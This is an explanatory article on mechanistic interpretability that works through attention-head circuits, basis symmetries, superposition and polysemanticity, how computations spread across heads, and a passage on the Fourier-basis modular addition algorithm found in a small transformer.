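# Computations spread across attention heads: basis alignment and superposition in transformers

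## What are attention heads, bases, features and superposition?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next one. Its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each token separately. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and many small models have a dozen heads per layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what algorithm a network runs by studying its weights and internal activity.

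Researchers often start with a single head, looking at which tokens it attends to and how its output changes the prediction. Sometimes this gives a simple description, such as "the head copies names" or "the head always attends to the previous token", but often it doesn't. Suppose a head responds to dates in one text and to quotation marks in another, and switching it off barely changes the prediction. The head may do several unrelated jobs, it may do part of one job that other heads complete, or a single head may be the wrong unit to study. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how a network can distribute information across its heads and coordinates, which is mostly a matter of linear algebra.

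### The residual stream and the attention head

The network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a result back. The stream has 768 dimensions in most of the small models in that paper. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up for that token. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating every score and dividing each result by their sum.

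In the sentence "They keep the offer in mind", the network should predict "mind" at the token "in", and the earlier word "keep" is a strong clue. But the vector at "in" contains no information about "keep" until an attention head moves that information there.

The head does this with four matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the present position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position up to it. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the attention score between the two positions is their dot product:

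$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

A softmax over all positions $j$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then computes a value $W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values with these weights, and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices therefore affect the head's output only through two products. $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the central matrix in the QK circuit, the part of the head that determines which positions it attends to. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the central matrix in the OV circuit, the part that determines what the head writes from those positions. In the example, the QK circuit produces a high score for the pair "in" and "keep", and the OV circuit turns the vector for "keep" into one that raises the logit of "mind".

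Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64, because a head's queries, keys and values have only 64 dimensions each. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A rank-one matrix has the form $uv^T$ and outputs $u$ scaled by the input's dot product with $v$. The rank limit on $W_{OV}$ means that a head can carry at most 64 independent quantities from one position to another, out of the 768 in the stream.

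Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the outputs. Later layers receive only the sum, which doesn't record which head contributed which part. How freely a network can redistribute a computation across heads depends on the symmetries of the attention weights, described in the next section.

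The computation in a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers can be expanded into a sum of terms. One term goes directly from the current token to the logits and can represent only bigram statistics, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Each head adds another term, built from a QK table that scores each pair of current and earlier tokens and an OV table that gives the effect of each earlier token on each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Together, the two tables give skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C", such as "keep … in mind".

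A single head cannot store such rules independently of one another. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit responds to "keep" by adding 3 to the logits of "mind" and "bay", before scaling by attention. At "in", the head then adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to both logits, so it promotes "keep … in bay" as strongly as "keep … in mind". This happens because the head's effect is a product $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$ of an attention term and an output term, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three tokens of the rule, and neither term depends on both $b$ and $c$. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained heads. Two heads can avoid the error, for instance if one handles "in" and the other handles "at".

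Studying heads one at a time did produce results in these small models. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied tokens, raising the probability of whatever they attended to. The authors considered this measure strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They also warned that a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already attends to that token and does the same work.

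An attention pattern can also be uninformative because the head is idle on that text. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that in popular models such as Llama, 98% of heads attend most to the first token, which often carries no meaning. They attribute this to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. A head with nothing to contribute must still put its attention somewhere, and the first token is the only one visible from every position. When they trained a small model with an altered softmax that lets the weights sum to less than 1, the first token received the most attention in 2% of cases, down from 53%.

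### Bases, rotations and privileged coordinates

A basis is a set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers, and different bases can describe the same vector equally well. The standard basis is the one the computer uses to store the network's vectors. Each of its axes corresponds to a single entry of the residual stream or a single neuron.

Suppose the stored vector is $x = (3, 1)$ in two dimensions. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new ones point along $u_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $u_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$. The coordinates of $x$ along them are its dot products with $u_1$ and $u_2$, which are $(2.83, -1.41)$. The vector itself is unchanged, and its squared length is still 10. If the next layer takes the dot product of $x$ with weights $w = (2, 0)$, the result is $w \cdot x = 6$. In the new coordinates the same weights are $(1.41, -1.41)$, and the result is still $2.83 \times 1.41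 + 1.41 \times 1.41 = 6$. A network that used the new coordinates throughout would behave identically.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that applying any invertible matrix $M$ to the vectors and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that read them gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. So if only linear maps act on a space, there is no reason for anything meaningful to line up with a stored coordinate.

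A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU, a common one, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It has no effect on $(3, 1)$, but in the turned coordinates it changes the same vector from $(2.83, -1.41)$ to $(2.83, 0)$, which is $(2, 2)$ in the original coordinates. The choice of axes now affects what the network computes, so it may be useful for a feature to have its own axis. Such a basis is called privileged. According to Elhage and colleagues (2021), the tokens, attention patterns and activations inside MLP layers of a transformer have privileged bases, while the residual stream and the queries, keys and values do not.

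A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single units but does not guarantee it. Features or computations that do line up with single units (neurons, coordinates or heads) are basis-aligned.

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on huge values, although this theory implies that all directions are equivalent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream, and found 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates in a typical layer. They measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error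 as causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update by that parameter's own gradient history.

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* uses a thought experiment to show why it is plausible that Adam favours particular coordinates. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent ends at the same model as it would without the rotations, while Adam ends at a different one. Kaul and colleagues compared the two optimisers on small language models and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent. The model trained by plain gradient descent was also the worst at prediction, so this comparison alone could mislead. But they also built a version of Adam that keeps its gradient history in rotated coordinates, and it removed the outliers with no loss of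 performance. They suspect that the outlier coordinates are by-products of the optimiser and don't represent anything meaningful in the text.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in 2022 and wrote with one of them in mind, on which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would give a neuron of its own. Most work in the field also assumes that features are directions. The network's vector is then a weighted sum

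$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m$$

in which $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Word embeddings gave early support for this: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

Suppose "plural" lies along $u_1$ from the example above, and "past tense" along $u_2$. A plural noun then gives the stored vector $(0.71, 0.71)$, and a past-tense verb gives $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The second coordinate is 0.71 in both cases, so a researcher who watched only that coordinate would conclude that it responds to two largely unrelated features. Such a unit is called polysemantic. The two features still have their own orthogonal directions and can be read off exactly, since the dot product with $u_1$ is 1 for the noun and 0 for the verb, and the dot product with $u_2$ is 0 for the noun and 1 for the verb.

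Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. For example, three features in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles. The best symmetrical arrangement sets them 120 degrees apart, where the dot product of any two is −0.5. If one feature is present at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are called interference, and a ReLU can remove them here because they are negative. But if two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true value. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at the same time. It works much better in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which can fit a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions, so each pair of features interferes only slightly.

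Lawrence Chan wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) to distinguish the two terms, because researchers and grantmakers kept confusing them. Polysemanticity is the observation that many units respond to several unrelated things. Chan cites vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice, and an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanation captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of those neurons. Superposition, the claim that features are directions and that there are more of them than dimensions, is one explanation of polysemanticity. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as the example of plurals and tenses shows. Chan applies the same distinction to attention heads.

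There are, on Chan's account, three ways to get polysemantic units without superposition:

- The features may be orthogonal directions that do not coincide with neurons, either because training settled on a workable but untidy solution, or because correlated features share a neuron, or because the computation itself has to mix them.
- The network may represent features non-linearly; in a one-layer transformer, for example, the softmax lets one token suppress the effect of another, which no sum of skip-trigrams can reproduce.
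- The network may have memorised its data with something like a look-up table over the bits of the input, in which case it has no features in any useful sense.

Chan's illustration of a computation that mixes its inputs is a tiny network trained to multiply two numbers. Since

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4},$$

a ReLU network can approximate the product by learning the two squares and subtracting. For $x = 3$ and $y = 2$ that gives $(25 - 1)/4 = 6$. Neurons in such a network respond to $x + y$ or to $x - y$, and someone who varied one input at a time would wonder why a single neuron fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large. The problem has exactly two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. One could object that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the true features and that the researcher merely picked the wrong ones to look for. Chan grants that this is partly a matter of perspective.

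A method that searches for a better basis can succeed completely when there is no superposition, because some rotation of the axes separates the activations into individual features. Under superposition there are more features than axes, so no rotation can separate them and the method must fail. Chan had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. He thought superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see, particularly in language models, where single neurons respond strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

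### Distributed representation, old and new

The idea that one unit can serve many concepts is much older than transformers. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, in which each entity has its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They already recognised that orthogonal patterns prevent interference altogether, but also remove the overlap that lets a network generalise. For example, if a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas is similar, its estimate that gorillas like onions also rises without further training.

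Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* applies the idea to structured objects such as strings of letters. The method multiplies every entry of a letter's pattern by every entry of the pattern for its position, then adds the products for all the letters together on the same set of units. Every unit therefore helps store every letter. Each letter can still be recovered exactly if the position patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. As the number of positions nears the number of units available to represent them, the patterns become less distinct and the stored string gradually degrades. Since the same scheme can also store strings exactly, spreading information over units is not what causes the errors.

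Neither account had separate names for the different meanings of "distributed". Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) proposed two, composition and superposition. For sixteen objects that combine four colours with four shapes, a local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red square activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible states. But the state for "red square" then need not share anything with the state for "red circle", and in general no weighted sum of the four neurons will pick out everything red. Olah counts this dense code as the extreme case of superposition.

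The two strategies share a limited set of states. A network with $m$ on–off neurons has $2^m$ states. If features can combine freely, $n$ of them need $2^n$ states, so at most $m$ features fit. If features never occur together, up to $2^m$ fit, though reading them out takes a nonlinearity. Sparse features lie in between, because some combinations occur but most never do, which leaves states free to represent more features.

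In a footnote, Olah mentions one more sense of "distributed", a rotated version of a representation that nobody would otherwise call distributed. Olah sets this case aside as trivial, since rotation doesn't change the geometry. It is less trivial for a researcher who studies attention heads one at a time, because rotation changes which heads and coordinates take part. An exact computation along rotated directions can then look, head by head, just like features in superposition.

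## Why can one computation spread over several attention heads?

Adding up the outputs of all the heads in a layer gives the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{layer}_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads and $j$ over the positions up to $i$. Each term is an attention weight times what head $h$ extracts from position $j$. Later layers receive only the total. If two different sets of heads produce the same total on every input, the network makes the same predictions with either set, so the training loss doesn't favour the set in which each head has one clear function.

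A later layer can still single out one head's contribution if that head writes to directions that nothing else uses. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that heads can easily do this, since each one works in a small subspace, often of 64 dimensions. But in a model with 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, giving each head of a single layer its own directions would use up the whole stream (12 × 64 = 768), leaving nothing for the token embeddings or the other layers.

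### Rearrangements that change nothing

Some rearrangements take place inside a single head. Take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, and replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^T W_K$. The attention score is then

$$x_i^T W_Q^T M^T (M^{-1})^T W_K\, x_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j,$$

which is what it was before. In the same way, replacing $W_V$ with $NW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$ leaves the product $W_{OV}$ unchanged for any invertible $N$. The individual entries of a query, key or value vector therefore have no fixed meaning. To compare two heads, a researcher should compare the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, not the four separate matrices.

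Rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, restricts the choice of $M$. It groups the 64 dimensions of a query or key into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score becomes $x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. Inserting $M$ leaves the score unchanged only if $M^T$ commutes with this rotation at every distance, which requires $M$ to act on each pair separately and only rotate and rescale it. $M$ then has two free parameters per pair, or 64 in all, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted matrix. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values, so it doesn't restrict $N$.

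Other rearrangements move content between heads. If two heads always have the same attention pattern $A$, their joint output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices, and any split of that sum works as long as each part stays within the rank limit of one head. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, each head has rank one, and the sum has to be the matrix on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

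The matrix has rank two, so neither head can supply it alone. In the first split, head 1 reads only the first coordinate of the stream and head 2 only the second. In the second split, head 1 reads the sum of the two coordinates and head 2 reads their difference. For the input $(1, 0)$, the total is $(2, 1)$ in both networks. In the first network, all of it comes from head 1. In the second, head 1 contributes $(1.5, 1.5)$ and head 2 contributes $(0.5, -0.5)$. Switching off head 2 would not change the output for this input in the first network but would change it to $(1.5, 1.5)$ in the second, even though the two networks behave identically when intact.

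Most of this freedom disappears when the heads have different attention patterns. Suppose head 1 gives the token a weight of 0.5 and head 2 gives it 0.1. The first split then produces $0.5 \times (2, 1) = (1, 0.5)$, and the second produces $0.5 \times (1.5, 1.5) + 0.1 \times (0.5, -0.5) = (0.8, 0.7)$. Because the outputs differ, moving content from one head to the other generally changes what the network computes.

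Content can move between heads without changing their combined output exactly when their attention patterns are linearly dependent. If there are numbers $c_h$, not all zero, for which $\sum_h c_h A^h = 0$ on every input, then adding $c_h D$ to each head's OV matrix changes nothing, for any matrix $D$ that keeps each OV matrix within its head's rank limit. Two equal patterns are the case $c = (1, -1)$. If a third head's pattern is always the average of two others, each of those two can take on half of its content. Patterns from separate softmaxes will rarely satisfy such an equation exactly on all text, though they may come close on much of it. A constant vector is an exception. It can move between any heads, whatever their patterns, because each head's attention weights sum to 1 and so any head can add the same constant at every position.

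Some evidence suggests that related heads in trained models are nearly interchangeable. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and the previous-token heads that supply them with information. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads, or the OV matrices among the previous-token heads, did not significantly reduce the probability of the right prediction. The paper's explanation is that the heads all pass information through one shared subspace. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation, or keeping only this subspace, changed accuracy drastically in opposite directions. These results don't show that one computation is split between the heads, since interchangeable heads might each do the whole computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*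 (2026) offers a hint of such splitting. It divides the query and key matrices into simple pieces, most of which have weight in every head.

### Does training favour some coordinates?

The network's output and loss have these symmetries, but the optimiser may not respect them. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a matrix stored as a product $UV^T$, which is also how a head stores $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Applying the same rotation to both factors leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo respect this symmetry, while Adam and other methods that rescale each coordinate separately do not. As a result, gradient descent from a small starting point tends towards low-rank solutions, while Adam from the same start does not. This result may not carry over to attention heads, where a softmax comes between the product and the loss.

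Adam also benefits from the standard basis. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that randomly rotating all of GPT-2's parameters slowed training by 16%. The outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream appear to come from Adam.

The outliers don't show whether ordinary coordinates carry information about the text. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran pairs of models on 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. Then they repeated the procedure after a random rotation, which preserves distances between the vectors but mixes the coordinates.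 If the stored coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would not affect the correlations.

Randomly rotating the coordinates lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and the drop occurred in all 12 pairs. The original coordinates also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and brain recordings of people reading the same sentences better than randomly rotated ones did. But a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the original coordinates on the comparisons with models and linguistic properties, so most of the relevant structure lies along other directions.

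The preference seems to be learned. Across five sizes of Pythia models, the gap between original and rotated coordinates averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and grew to 0.014 by the end, mostly late in training. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible source but did not test it. They found the same overall pattern in Mamba, which has no attention, so attention heads can't be the whole explanation.

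*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides evidence on how free the choice of basis is, from 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. After Oskin aligned two models from different random seeds by the directions that determine their predictions, the directions they used for intermediate concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than for unrelated models. Oskin also drew a basis at random before training and added a loss term that favoured it. The models adopted that basis and did no worse on later tests. These results are compatible with the small preference that de Varda and colleagues measured, partly because de Varda and colleagues allowed any coordinate in one model to match any coordinate in the other. Neither study addresses how computation is divided between heads, since all heads can contribute to the same coordinate of the stream.

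### Transformers trained on several independent processes

Nobody knows exactly which computations a model should perform on ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking head is part of a computation shared with other heads. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which the best prediction method is known.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. It moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. To predict well, a model has to estimate how likely each hidden state is. A token seen $n$ steps ago is evidence about the state at that time, and its relevance to the present state shrinks with every step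 by a factor $\lambda = 1 - 3x$, which is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. For $x = 0.15$, $\lambda$ is 0.55, so the evidence has a relative weight of 0.55 after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three. In a one-layer transformer with a single head, the attention weights followed this decay closely and hardly depended on which tokens were present.

When $x$ is above one third, $\lambda$ is negative. The process then tends to leave its current state, so being in a state one step ago is evidence against being there now, and being there two steps ago is slight evidence for it. The correct weights therefore alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternation, and the single-head model learned an incomplete solution and predicted worse. With a second head, the model learned the solution that the theory predicts. One head handles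 even distances and the other handles odd distances. They write in opposite directions, so the alternating pattern appears only when their outputs are combined.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes at once, three of them versions of Mess3, and merged their outputs into a single token from a set of 432. The data didn't indicate that a token had parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, because each of the five processes, or factors, has a three-dimensional state and probabilities sum to 1. Tracking each factor separately takes two dimensions per factor, or 10 in all. In a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 95% of the variation ended up in about 10 dimensions, compared with the 135 that the combined scheme would need. Larger models with a 480-dimensional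 stream, enough for the full combined scheme, gave similar results. Each factor had its own subspace at right angles to the others, so this representation involves no superposition.

One might expect a model that keeps five factors so neatly apart to have separate heads for them as well. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examined this and found that it need not. The updates for each factor constrain only the sum of what all the heads deliver to that factor's subspace. The study describes three regimes:

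- A head may specialise in one factor.
- Several heads may combine to handle one factor.
- A head may contribute to several factors at once, which makes it polysemantic.

Which regime appears depends on the eigenvalues of the processes, the number of heads available, and the course of training. The formulas for Mess3 make it possible to see why. Two factors with the same positive $\lambda$ need the same attention pattern, so one head can serve both, writing to each factor's subspace. Two factors with different positive values need two patterns, and so at least two heads. The case of $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\lambda = -0.4$ is more surprising:

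| Distance to earlier token | Weight needed for factor 1 | Weight needed for factor 2 | Even-distance head | Odd-distance head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.064 | −0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0 |

Factor 1 needs the sum of the two heads, and factor 2 needs the even-distance head minus the odd-distance head. Two heads are therefore enough to compute both factors exactly, with the rest of each head's attention going to the current token. The odd-distance head writes to factor 1's subspace with a plus sign and to factor 2's with a minus sign. Each head contributes to both factors, so neither factor has its own head. With a third head, factor 1 could have one to itself, so the number of heads affects how the factors are spread across them.

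To recover the computation in such cases, the ICML study introduces effective subspace attention. This is a scalar that combines the heads' attention patterns with the way their OV circuits route information into a factor's subspace. It measures what the heads deliver to that subspace together, and this stays the same however they divide the work. In a case as simple as the one in the table, a quantity of this kind is

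$$E_f(i, j) = \sum_h g^h_f\, A^h_{ij},$$

where $g^h_f$ is the strength, with its sign, with which head $h$ writes to the subspace of factor $f$. For factor 2 the strengths are 1 and −1, and the sum gives −0.4, 0.16, −0.064 and so on, although neither head's attention pattern looks like this. Piotrowski and colleagues checked their two-head model with a similar difference, multiplying each head's attention by the length of the vector it writes.

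The measure requires knowing the subspace, which is known for the artificial processes but would first have to be found in a language model. The experiments show that training can produce shared circuits for independent computations, but they don't show how common such circuits are in models trained on text.

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) mathematically analysed how heads specialise during training on a simplified task. They built their model to capture a pattern seen in practice, in which many heads remain redundant and learn similar representations. In the model, no head specialises at first, and later the heads align one after another with the different signals in the data. Redundant heads are the most likely to have nearly equal attention patterns, which would give them the most freedom to share content.

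### How many heads does a function need?

In the examples so far, spreading was mostly one option among several. For some functions it is unavoidable, at least when little processing follows the attention layer. The simplest is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. Suppose a single head attends to the two bits from a separate final token, giving each 0 a weight proportional to $\alpha_0$ and each 1 a weight proportional to $\alpha_1$. With value vectors $v_0$ and $v_1$, its output is $v_0$ for the input 00 and $v_1$ for 11. For 01 and 10 it is

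$$\frac{\alpha_0 v_0 + \alpha_1 v_1}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1},$$

a point on the line segment between $v_0$ and $v_1$. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the output's entries and compares it with a threshold. If both ends of a segment fall on one side of the threshold, so does everything in between, and the classifier can't separate 01 and 10 from the other two inputs. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, credit this argument to Viswanathan. It holds however many dimensions the head has and however precise its numbers are.

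Two heads solve the problem. Let both use the bit itself as the value, and let head 1 give a 1 nine times the weight of a 0, while head 2 does the reverse:

| Input | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 minus head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Head 1 roughly computes OR and head 2 roughly computes AND. If head 2 writes its result with a minus sign, the sum is 0.8 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise, so any threshold between those two values gives XOR.

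Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extended this to the parity of any number of bits. Parity generalises XOR and equals 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. They proved that one attention layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, even with unlimited dimensions and precision.

The proof of the second part uses the fact that each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of terms that depend on at most one bit each. The denominators are positive, so multiplying by all $k$ of them doesn't change the sign of the layer's decision. The result is a sum of products with $k$ factors each, so every product is independent of at least one of the $k+1$ bits. Suppose we add up this expression over all possible inputs, with a minus sign for those with an odd number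 of 1s. Flipping a bit that a product doesn't depend on reverses the sign in front of the product without changing its value, so the total is zero. But if the layer computed parity correctly, every input would contribute at least zero and some would contribute a positive amount, so the total could not be zero.

Some functions need far more heads than parity. Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that $2^n$ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need a number of heads that grows at least as fast as $2^n/n^2$.

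These limits apply to a single attention layer with a linear readout, and more processing afterwards relaxes them. Hsu and Xu allowed the readout to be a polynomial of degree $D$ and proved that $H$ heads can compute the parity of $n$ bits if and only if $D \times H \ge n$. The parity of 12 bits takes 12 heads with a linear readout, but four with a cubic one. If a neural network follows the attention layer, a single head with enough dimensions or precision can approximate nearly any function. Transformers have such networks in their MLP layers, so the theorems don't prove that a language model must spread any particular computation over its heads.

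Spreading a computation over several heads can also save resources when one head could do it alone. Hsu and Xu considered finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list with linear classifiers. For a single head, they derived a lower bound on the number of dimensions multiplied by a measure of numerical precision and size. For lists of 20,001 whole numbers between 1 and 100 million, this product must be at least 10,000. Their two-head construction, which uses one head for the minimum and another for the maximum, needs only about 680 per head. The bound shows an advantage for two heads only on large problems. With numbers up to 10,000, it is at most 100, which is less than each head in the two-head construction uses.

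## What does an exact algorithm in a non-standard basis look like?

Chan's multiplication example, in which a small network computes $xy$ from the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$, is simple enough to build by hand. A ReLU neuron can't square a number, but several together can come close. For $s \ge 0$, the sum

$$q(s) = \text{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) + \dots$$

equals $s^2$ at every whole number and joins these points with straight lines. For $s = 5$ it gives $5 + 2(4+3+2+1) = 25$. A mirrored set of neurons handles negative values. If $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 5, ten neurons are enough for $x+y$ and ten more for $x-y$, and the output is $(q(x+y) - q(x-y))/4$.

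The result is exact when $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers. For $x = y = 1.25$ it is $6.5/4 = 1.625$ instead of 1.5625. The error is at most 0.0625, and doubling the number of neurons divides this maximum by four.

Two of the twenty neurons respond like this:

| Input $(x, y)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x+y-3)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-y-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 5) | 3 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 7 | 0 |

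Changing one input at a time from (1, 1) suggests that the first neuron fires when "$x$ or $y$ is large", and the second when "$x$ is large, unless $y$ is too". Both descriptions are correct, but twenty like them don't explain the algorithm. In the rotated coordinates $x+y$ and $x-y$, each neuron depends on only one coordinate and has one bend. The small errors come from the spacing of the bends, not from superposition.

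### Adding numbers by rotation

Transformers that learn modular addition use a less obvious change of basis. Addition modulo $P$ keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by $P$, so $9 + 5 = 2$ on a 12-hour clock.

To compute this by rotation, place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle of $30a$ degrees. Its coordinates are $(\cos 30a, \sin 30a)$, so 9 becomes $(0, -1)$ and 5 becomes $(-0.87, 0.5)$. The standard formulas for the sum of two angles are

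$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

They give $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. The point $(0.5, 0.87)$ lies at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The answer is the candidate $c$ whose position has the largest dot product with this point. The dot product is $\cos 30(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer but still 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3. A second circle, on which each step is 150 degrees instead of 30, separates the answer from its neighbours better. The numbers go around this circle five times, so its frequency is 5.

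| Distance from right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The sine and cosine waves at all possible frequencies form the Fourier basis. In the standard basis, where every number has its own coordinate, the same calculation is a table of 144 apparently unrelated sums.

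### The algorithm in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives the tokens $a$, $b$ and "=", and predicts the answer at the "=" position. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it was almost always right on the rest.

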